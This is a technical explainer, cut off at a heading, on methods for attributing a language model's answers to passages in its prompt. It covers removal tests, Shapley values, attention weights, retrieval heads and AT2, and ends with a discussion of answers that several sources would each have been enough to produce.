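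Measuring the effects on a smaller model of the same family saves the most time. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the target's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model at 0.88. The smaller model can supply the final scores or a shortlist for the large model to check. Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer.

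Scores from a smaller model are riskier to rely on than the correlations suggest, because they show which passages affected that model. If the large model has learned a fact that the small one hasn't, the small model will depend on a passage that the large one doesn't need.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that fades passages out gradually and uses derivatives to estimate the effect of removing them completely. The number of model runs depends on the accuracy required and doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. This guarantee assumes that complicated interactions between passages have small effects. The only experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, few enough that deleting each one in turn might have been faster.

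### Passages that work in combination

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing each passage alone can miss passages that support an answer only in combination. Suppose one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" probable. Leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time, can identify both passages because the conclusion depends on both, but it has trouble when either of two passages would be enough.

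Shapley values are meant to handle both cases. To calculate a passage's Shapley value, a tester adds the passage to many different subsets of the others and averages how much it raises the answer's probability. Five passages have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes exact computation as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

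TracLLM reduces the work by scoring passages in groups. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it can split them into ten groups of 20, keep the five groups with the highest scores, halve each of these and repeat until every group contains one passage. This requires scoring about 60 groups. TracLLM also averages only the largest effects, for example the top 20%, because the sentence about Alice and Bob has no effect in subsets that lack the sentence about Bob and Charlie. In one test, TracLLM found 89% of the false passages an attacker had planted among search results.

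Other methods make the Shapley calculation easier by replacing the model with something simpler. In *TokenShapley* (2025), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues record the model's internal state before each word of the context, along with the word that follows. To explain a word in the answer, they find the recorded states most similar to the model's state just before it wrote that word, and let the words stored with them vote on the next word. They then compute exact Shapley values for this vote. *MaxShapley* (2025) scores how well each source supports the answer's key points and divides credit using those scores. Neither calculation measures what the model does when a passage is removed, and MaxShapley's scores reflect a source's support for the answer more than its effect on the model.

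### Comparing predictions with and without context

MIRAGE, from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first asks which words of the answer depended on the context at all. It keeps the answer fixed, removes all the passages, and measures how far the model's predictions shift at each token:

$$m_i = \sum_t P_i(t)\,\log\frac{P_i(t)}{Q_i(t)}$$

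$P_i(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $i$ with the passages, and $Q_i(t)$ is its probability without them. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the one in the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the passages. If its probability without them is 0.1, the shift is 1.76. If its probability without them is 0.8, the shift is 0.04, because the model would probably have written the same token anyway.

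In its simplest version, MIRAGE selects answer tokens whose shift is more than one standard deviation above the answer's average. For each, it finds the word that would have been most probable without the passages. It then uses gradients to find the context tokens that most affect the difference between the two words' probabilities, and cites the documents containing them. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each selected token. The gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, so they only approximate the effect of deleting a document.

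In one example, a model wrote that entering a code could prevent false alarms and cited a document about stopping the siren after a false alarm. A separate model that checks whether documents support claims accepted the citation, but MIRAGE cited nothing. In another run, the model wrote that a password could cancel the alarm, and MIRAGE cited the document.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an 11-billion-parameter support checker that received English translations. The labels recorded whether each document supported the answer, so this is evidence that MIRAGE's citations are plausible, but not a direct test of whether they are faithful.

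### How the methods score

A more direct test deletes the $k$ passages that a method ranks highest and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. For an answer $R$, a context $C$ and the top-ranked passages $T_k$, the top-k log-probability drop is

$$\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k)$$

A drop of 2.3 in the answer's natural log-probability means the answer became about ten times less probable. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead measures how well the attribution scores rank the effects of random deletions.

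In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods on both measures. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, with the top-1 drop first and the LDS second. The task in the third dataset is to summarize news articles.

| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 / 0.97 | 41.7 / 0.87 | 52.8 / 0.94 |
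| AttriBoT | 38.9 / 0.88 | 23.3 / 0.76 | 52.5 / 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 / 0.64 | 22.3 / 0.71 | 42.8 / 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 / 0.39 | 0.9 / 0.12 | 6.8 / 0.26 |

No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures the drop from removing each passage and picks the largest. ContextCite's lead over AttriBoT therefore suggests that AttriBoT's approximations often missed the most important passage. On Qwen3 8B, the order reversed. AttriBoT's drop on HotpotQA was 92.2 and ContextCite's was 45.2, although ContextCite still had a slightly higher LDS. On Qwen3 32B, the two were nearly tied on both question-answering datasets.

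The LDS values are far higher than most of those for training data, so removal scores can predict the effects of further removals quite accurately. A user can check this for a single answer by leaving a few random deletions out of the score calculation and testing whether the scores predict their effects.

### When deletion changes more than it should

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. If the model had answered that Charlie visits San Francisco, the sentence about New York would get a high score, though it doesn't mention San Francisco. Deleting the first two sentences leaves "He" with no referent.

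ContextCite also removes about half of the sentences each time, which can leave a text unlike the model's usual input. The answer may then become less probable because the prompt is confusing, even if the missing sentences contained nothing useful. A tester can replace each deleted sentence with a placeholder, but a text full of placeholders is unusual too.

### When the answer depends on its own earlier text

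A removal test can also miss a passage that the answer relied on. Suppose a passage gives a man's birth year, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the passage makes the first sentence much less probable. But the test for the second sentence keeps the first one in place, so the model can still calculate the age. The second sentence remains just as probable, and the passage scores close to zero for it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as an indirect attribution that ContextCite would not identify.

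The problem is greater for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning may copy everything useful from the passages, so deleting the passages afterwards hardly affects the final answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose attributing the answer to parts of the reasoning, a task they call thought attribution. Tracing those parts back to the passages would take a second round of tests.

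A tester can also delete the passage and have the model write the whole answer again. This includes the indirect effects, but the new answer may differ by chance or word the same claim differently, so the tester needs repeated runs and a way to compare meanings.

### Grading removal by removal

The top-k drop and the LDS can't reveal most of these problems, because they use the same deletions as the methods they evaluate. If deleting a sentence disrupts the model's output, the sentence gets a high score, and deleting it again in the test confirms that score. If a passage affects the answer through earlier text, both the score and the test miss the effect. And if the model learned a fact in training, a passage that states the fact may get a low score that still passes the test.

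Trinh and colleagues also argue that these measures favour particular methods. The top-1 drop is nearly what leave-one-out computes, and the LDS resembles the objective that ContextCite fits. This may partly explain TokenShapley's low scores, since it was designed to find the evidence for a particular number or name and reportedly improved accuracy on that task by 11% to 23%.

As an alternative, Trinh and colleagues measured whether models answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, with six passages per question. For Qwen3 32B, the passage that TracLLM ranked first recovered 86% of the accuracy that the full context had added when it was the only passage provided, and deleting it lost 25%. ContextCite's top passage recovered 57%, and deleting it lost 7%. TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings, although it had trailed ContextCite on the LDS throughout.

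The accuracy test still deletes passages, so it has the same problems with pronouns and unnatural prompts. Methods also get no credit for finding a passage that caused a wrong answer, which is often what someone investigating an error wants to find.

### Testing a closed model

Someone using a commercial model can't run MIRAGE because it needs the model's weights. Some services return token probabilities, and *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) used these to attribute answers within a fixed number of queries.

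Without the model's probabilities, a user can still delete part of the prompt and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) did this with a question about how many hours two people need to finish a puzzle. With the full prompt, the model answered "1" five times out of five. Without the instruction to convert to hours, it usually answered "60", the number of minutes. Without the puzzle's size and the people's speeds, it guessed small numbers of hours. A guess of "1" would count as no change, even though the model had lost all the information it needed.

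Five samples also give only a rough measure of a deletion's effect. If a deletion lowers the probability of an answer from near certainty to 0.7, all five samples will still match the original 17% of the time. For a long answer, the user has to compare meanings, because the wording will vary even when no passage is deleted.

Repeated sampling can also estimate the missing probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes drawing many samples of each next token, given the text before it, and counting how often each token appears. With 50 samples per token, a 100-token answer takes 5,000 samples for each version of the prompt. The user must also be able to make the model continue from a partly written answer.

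Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid these repeated queries by training a separate model on a closed model's prompts and responses. The separate model then scores the sentences of a new prompt without querying the closed model again. These scores are predictions based on the closed model's past behaviour, so a user who needs to know whether a sentence affected a particular answer would still have to delete that sentence and see what changes.

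Deleting passages also requires control of the prompt. If a chat service searches the web and assembles the prompt itself, its users can't delete a passage. They can paste the cited pages into their own prompt, but the service may have given the model different extracts, or other pages that it never cited.

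## Can attention weights show which passage the model used?

The model computes attention weights while it writes the answer, so they need no extra runs, unlike removal tests. They also look like a record of what the model used, because they measure how strongly each step of the calculation drew on each earlier token.

### How attention works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are separate calculations with their own parameters. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about a thousand heads in total.

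Each head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, then mixes their values. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give the standard formula for the output at position $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}$$

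Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each head's output is a weighted average of the values. The layer then adds up the outputs of all its heads.

In the earlier prompt about Ana, who works at an aquarium in Lisbon, an attention head might give the token "Lisbon" a weight of 0.7 just before the model names her city. That weight alone would not show that the model took the city from that passage.

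### What a large weight can hide

A large weight on a small value vector adds little to the output. The direction of the vector matters too, because values that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone combine these factors into a contribution weight:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

where $o_i$ is the output and $v_j$ is now the value after the head's final projection. The contributions add up to 1, and a negative one means that the token pushed against the output. In this example, the output is $(1, 0.5)$:

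| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | −0.16 |
| "Lisbon" | 0.15 | (8, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 0.96 |
| "chess" | 0.05 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.5) | 0.20 |

The first token has most of the attention but slightly opposes the result, while "Lisbon" supplies nearly all of it.

To compare the two measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the values of high-scoring tokens to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Predictions worsened most when the tokens were chosen by contribution weight and least when they were chosen by attention weight. Choosing tokens by attention multiplied by the size of the value vector gave results in between.

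The example puts most of the weight on the first token because real heads often do this, whatever the first token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to put weight on some token even when no earlier token is relevant. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key lies at a small angle to most queries, which gives it a high weight, but its value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. If 90% of the weight is on a vector of length 0.1 and the rest is on vectors of length 1, the output's length is at most 0.19, so the head changes almost nothing.

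Leaving out the first token removes only part of the problem. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) attributes most of the mismatch between attention and value vectors to the sink, but some remains without it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone had already excluded sinks from their main removal tests, and attention weights still did worst. Sinks may also do more than absorb spare attention. In the same paper's analysis, they counteract small, unwanted contributions from other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites evidence that sinks carry information about the whole input. Neither role helps identify which passage an answer came from.

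Attention weights also refer to positions, and after the first layer the vector at a position holds information from other tokens as well as its own. In "The aquarium is in Lisbon. Ana works there", an early head can copy the city into the vector for "there". If a later head puts its weight on "there", it can supply "Lisbon" to the answer while its weights point to the second sentence rather than the first. The same can happen between passages, since the vectors for a later passage can contain information from an earlier one.

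### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. They mostly studied classifiers far smaller and simpler than current language models. A typical classifier used an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and carries information forward from earlier words, to produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a decision, such as whether a film review was positive.

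Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used Kendall's tau to compare the weights with leave-one-out effects, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. For their LSTM models, the average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets. Leave-one-out effects generally agreed better with gradients than with attention.

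Jain and Wallace also expected that different weights would lead to different decisions. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". They replaced its weights with a set that emphasised "was", kept the rest of the model fixed, and got the same score of 0.01 (very negative). Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. For many texts in other datasets, they found almost completely different weights that barely changed the output. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

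In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights show how important each vector entering the attention layer is, whatever earlier layers had put into it. They set weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But when LSTM-like models attended to whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 85% of documents, probably in part because several sentences supported the same answer.

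They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Similarly, Jain and Wallace found that attention's average correlation with gradients was 0.08 to 0.47 for LSTM models, but 0.48 to 0.84 for models that processed each word separately. Much of the problem seems to come from the mixing that happens before the attention layer.

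Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, and it might never produce the ones Jain and Wallace inserted. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. A decision between two classes comes down to one number, and a film review in their data had 179 words on average, so it isn't surprising that many different sets of weights give the same result.

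Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on four datasets, although the attention weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news datasets because a model forced to weight all words equally did almost as well on them as one with learned attention, so they couldn't be used to test whether attention explains predictions.

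They also gave various attention weights to a simple classifier that processed each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
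| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, while weights from the second model mostly hurt it, so attention weights are clearly not arbitrary. But this test only shows that the weights are useful to a different model, not which words the original model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, because their second models reached similar decisions with different weights.

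These results don't carry over directly to a language model, which has about a thousand heads instead of one attention layer and writes text instead of choosing between a few labels. With so many heads, some may be informative even if most aren't.

### Retrieval heads

Some attention heads specialise in copying from the prompt. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking a question that only this sentence answered. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that received the head's largest attention weight while the model was writing that same token. A head that did this for 9 of the sentence's 10 tokens scored 0.9.

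Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model. In all four model families they studied, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Models trained further for chat or for longer prompts used mostly the same retrieval heads as the originals.

Disabling heads gave causal evidence. With 50 retrieval heads disabled, about 5% of all heads, every model failed more than half of the hidden-sentence tests, while disabling random heads had much less effect. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model might recall the sandwich from the hidden sentence but not the park. With all of them disabled, it invented a different activity. Models also made some errors with every head working. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token. In other cases, they were active but focused on the wrong part of the text.

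These heads also help distinguish answers taken from the prompt from answers recalled from memory. On questions about recent news articles that the model couldn't have learned in training, disabling retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%, depending on how many were disabled. Disabling them made little difference when the model answered exam, multi-step or arithmetic questions directly, but did much more harm when it wrote out its reasoning first, since it then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

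One could attribute an answer using only the attention weights of the retrieval heads. This would suit answers that copy a passage, but the score used to identify these heads requires an exact match between the token read and the token written. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason from it, and that heads chosen this way don't transfer well between subjects. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads at each step as the model writes, and uses their weights to decide which parts of the prompt the model can see.

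### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses removal tests to learn how well each head's attention indicates a source's effect. They illustrate this with a report of an American football game and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. As the model listed field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 put large weights on those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended mostly to unrelated words.

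AT2 gives each head one coefficient. The score of source $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gave to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. Developers learn the coefficients once for each model:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers to them.
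2. For each answer, block a random half or so of the source tokens and measure the answer's probability. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the total score of the unblocked tokens correlates as closely as possible with the answer's log-odds.

Once the removal tests have set a coefficient for each attention head, passages can be scored for a new answer without any more removals. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.30 and passage B 0.05, while another gives A 0.10 and B 0.60. The plain average ranks B first, at 0.325 to A's 0.20. If the coefficients are 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the weighted sum ranks A first, at 0.31 to B's 0.11.

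Blocking a token hides it from every head in every layer, so the measured effects include the loss of any information that would have travelled through other positions. But AT2 still assigns its scores to the positions the heads attend to, so if every useful head attended to "there", AT2 couldn't credit "Lisbon".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on questions and summaries from four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On both the LDS and the top-5 log-probability drop, AT2 beat a plain average over attention heads and a gradient method. It did about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

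Scoring an answer with AT2 took less than half the time of one pass through the model, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. Repeated removal needs at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 passes, so the method saves computation only after roughly 2,000 answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard less important passages, then asked the model again. Its answers to HotpotQA questions improved more than when they chose the passages with 32 removals per question.

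### Attributing an answer to its reasoning

The same method can score the steps that a model writes before its final answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using coefficients learned from law, logic and mathematics problems. As with passages, AT2 beat the plain average and gradients and was comparable to repeated removal, both on questions about paragraphs and on survey questions about world affairs.

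In one survey question, the model had to say how important it is that religious minorities can practise freely. It wrote in its answer that this promotes "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability", and AT2 gave high scores to earlier uses of the same phrase in the model's reasoning. These scores show which step the answer restated, but not why the model wrote that step.

AT2's scores are trustworthy to the extent that they predict the effects of removing passages, so they can't be better evidence of influence than those effects are. Like removal tests, AT2 misses a passage that acts only through earlier text in the answer, and like other additive scores, it can't represent passages that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note a problem with attention itself, which may reflect likely words that don't appear in the answer. If a model gives "cat" a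 probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to text relevant to both words, whichever one it writes.

### Signals that separate prompt from memory

Attention to a passage can't show that the model needed it, because the model might have given the same answer from knowledge stored in its parameters. Some researchers therefore examine the model's hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, for signs of whether it is relying on the prompt or on that stored knowledge.

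In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered from memory. For each question, they wrote one passage that agreed with the model's answer and another that contradicted it. If the model had answered "Paris", for example, the contradicting passage named Rome. When given the contradicting passages, Llama 3.1 8B followed the passage on 75 of 120 questions, followed its memory on 37, and gave some other answer on 8.

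They then subtracted the model's hidden state with the agreeing passage from its state with the conflicting one. The size of this difference predicted which source the model would follow, with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair of cases, one for each source, in the right order. ContextCite scored 0.87. The position of the difference along its main direction of variation was a much weaker predictor, at 0.59.

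The direction was more useful than the size for changing the model's choice. Yu and colleagues learned the direction from one set of questions, then added it to the hidden states on held-out questions, leaving the prompts unchanged. This switched 24 of 110 Llama answers from memory to the passage. An equally large change based on size alone switched none and did far more damage to the model's other answers. The direction also worked on a second dataset without refitting. When another model, OLMo 2, wrote whole paragraphs, 12.5% of its claims came from the passage. Pushing it towards the passage raised that share to 51%, and pushing it towards memory lowered it to 4.2%.

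This is stronger validation than prediction alone because it shows that the direction can affect which source the model follows. It doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose, and about four in five of the Llama answers didn't switch. Yu and colleagues also used hidden states to tell texts that a model had trained on from texts it hadn't, but the results were close to chance.

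Predicting whether the model will use a passage or its own memory requires running it on two versions of the passage, one that agrees with its memory and one that doesn't. A user checking an ordinary answer has only one version. When the passage and the model's memory agree, Yu and colleagues' experiments can't determine which one the answer came from.

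## What if no single source made the difference?

If two passages in a prompt state the same fact, the model may need one of them to produce its answer, but either would be enough. An answer is overdetermined when several sources would each have been enough to produce it. Even exact measurements wouldn't solve this problem, because removing only one of the two passages would change nothing. The difficulty is in defining what it means to be the source of an answer.

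### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains passage A, passage B or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. A third passage, C, is irrelevant. Deleting A leaves B in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A's leave-one-out effect is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. A and B therefore get the same score as C, although deleting both would lower the probability to 0.1.

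Shapley values average a passage's effect over all the orders in which a tester could add the passages to an empty prompt. Three passages have six possible orders. In three of them, A comes before B and raises the probability by 0.8. In the other three, B has already raised it, so A adds nothing. The average is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and zero for C.

According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Three of them determine the scores in the example. The scores must add up to the total effect of 0.8, passages that contribute equally to every combination must get equal scores, and a passage that never contributes must get zero. The fourth lets users add up scores across questions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to teams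 of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out gives no agent any credit, while a reasonable rule gives clones equal shares.

A Shapley value of 0.4 doesn't show that A and B were alternatives, because A would get the same score if the answer needed both passages.

| Situation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of adding A alone | Effect of removing A | Shapley value of A |
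|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Only A matters | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The model already knows | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two passages, the Shapley value of A is the average of two effects: adding A alone, and removing A when both passages are present. Reporting the two effects separately distinguishes all four situations, so averaging them loses useful information. If the model can already give the answer without either passage, every score is zero under every rule.

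For longer prompts, measuring a passage's effect alone and its effect when removed is not always enough. Suppose the answer needs A together with either B or another passage, D. Then B has no effect in either test, just like an irrelevant passage. Its Shapley value is 0.13, because adding B makes a difference in one of the six possible orders (A, B, D).

Equal shares also reward duplication if the scores determine payment. Suppose the publisher of A posts the same page twice and both copies reach the prompt. Three passages now share the 0.8, and the publisher's total rises from 0.40 to 0.53. *MaxShapley* uses exact Shapley values as its standard of attribution quality, so a good result on that test can't show whether the split is fair.

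### Backup causes

The leave-one-out effect is a numerical version of the counterfactual theory of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) attributes the best-known form of this theory to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Where chance is involved, the first event only has to have been much less likely without the second. The drop in an answer's probability when a source is removed measures something close to this.

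The theory has trouble with backup causes. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, who would have fired otherwise, holds back. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin's shot, but that shot still caused his death. Lewis's solution was to follow the chain of events. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the first assassin.

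A model's memory can be a backup of this kind. If the model takes an answer from a passage but would otherwise have recalled that answer from memory, deleting the passage has no effect. To trace how the passage led to the answer, a researcher would have to intervene in the model's computation after it has read the passage, as experiments that disable retrieval heads roughly do.

Following the causal chain doesn't help when both causes act fully. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a man whose heart is hit by two bullets from a firing squad at the same moment. People hesitate to say that either bullet caused his death. Neither bullet was necessary for him to die, but at least one had to hit him. For passages in a prompt, the same reasoning supports naming "A or B" as the cause, rather than either passage separately.

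Mackie's own account starts with the example of a house fire. A short circuit can't start a fire without flammable material nearby, and a fire could also start in some other way. But the short circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. On his account, saying that the short circuit caused the fire also implies that no other sufficient set was present. The account therefore doesn't fit the case of the two bullets, where another sufficient set was present.

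The legal scholar Richard Wright built on this work in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* gives his definition of a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The definition allows for other sufficient sets, so each bullet counts as a cause. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that this test should replace the simple counterfactual one. The Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* defends the opposite view, that nothing causes an outcome that would have happened anyway.

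Leave-one-out follows that stricter view, under which neither A nor B is a cause. Shapley values pick out the same sources as NESS in simple cases like these, where adding a passage never makes the answer less likely and the answer is either likely or unlikely. In such cases, any passage that makes a difference when added to some combination of the others gets a score above zero. But NESS only determines whether something is a cause, so it gives no reason to score A at 0.4 instead of 0.8.

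TracLLM, as Trinh and colleagues implement it, scores a passage by its effect when added alone or twice its effect when removed, whichever is larger. It would therefore give both A and B full credit. This suits someone who wants to find every passage that could have produced a false answer, since deleting only one would not fix the problem.

### Copies in real documents

Long reports often repeat their main figures in charts, text and summaries. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two benchmarks of questions about documents with text and images. A copy of a required fact appeared outside the location marked as the source for 19.5% of questions in one benchmark and 28% in the other. The share was 54% for financial reports but 4% for tutorial slides. A language model labelled the copies, and two human reviewers who checked 60 questions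 found that it had missed some, so the true rates may be closer to a third.

Yuan and colleagues then covered facts with gray boxes and asked the questions again. Each six-page prompt included both the marked location and a copy. The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Marked location covered | Every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
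| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

For facts without a copy, covering the marked location left only 11% to 33% of answers correct. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but covering random lines of the same area had a much smaller effect. Some answers stayed correct even after every known copy was removed, because the fact was still visible elsewhere, for example in a figure.

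Covering one location tests whether the model needed that location, while covering every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test can show which copy the model read.

Confusing these questions causes practical problems. The EVICT system covers the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if nothing changes. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the marked location, such a system would withhold 86% of its correct answers to the questions with copies. Benchmarks can also hide the problem by discarding ambiguous cases, as DocAttriBench does when it finds its correct sources by covering one element at a time. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had labelled, it kept 68% of those without copies and 37% of those with copies.

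ContextCite, which fits its scores to random deletions, gives the copies nonzero scores but misrepresents their effect. Suppose A and B are alternatives, so the answer's log-odds are −2.2 when both are missing and 2.2 otherwise. The regression gives each passage a coefficient of 2.2, half what a single source would get. It predicts that deleting A will lower the answer's probability from 0.96 to 0.75, but deleting A actually has no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear model to fail in such cases.

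The credit shrinks further with more copies. With five, each copy affects the answer only when the other four are all missing, which happens in 1 of 16 random deletions. Each gets a coefficient of about 0.27, and the five together get 1.4 instead of 4.4. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the marked block of text scored about a third of what it would have scored without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.

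A tester who finds the copies first can remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for other places that stated the same fact. When they covered every place it found, they closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy, although the model found only about half of the pages with copies.

### When the model already knows the answer

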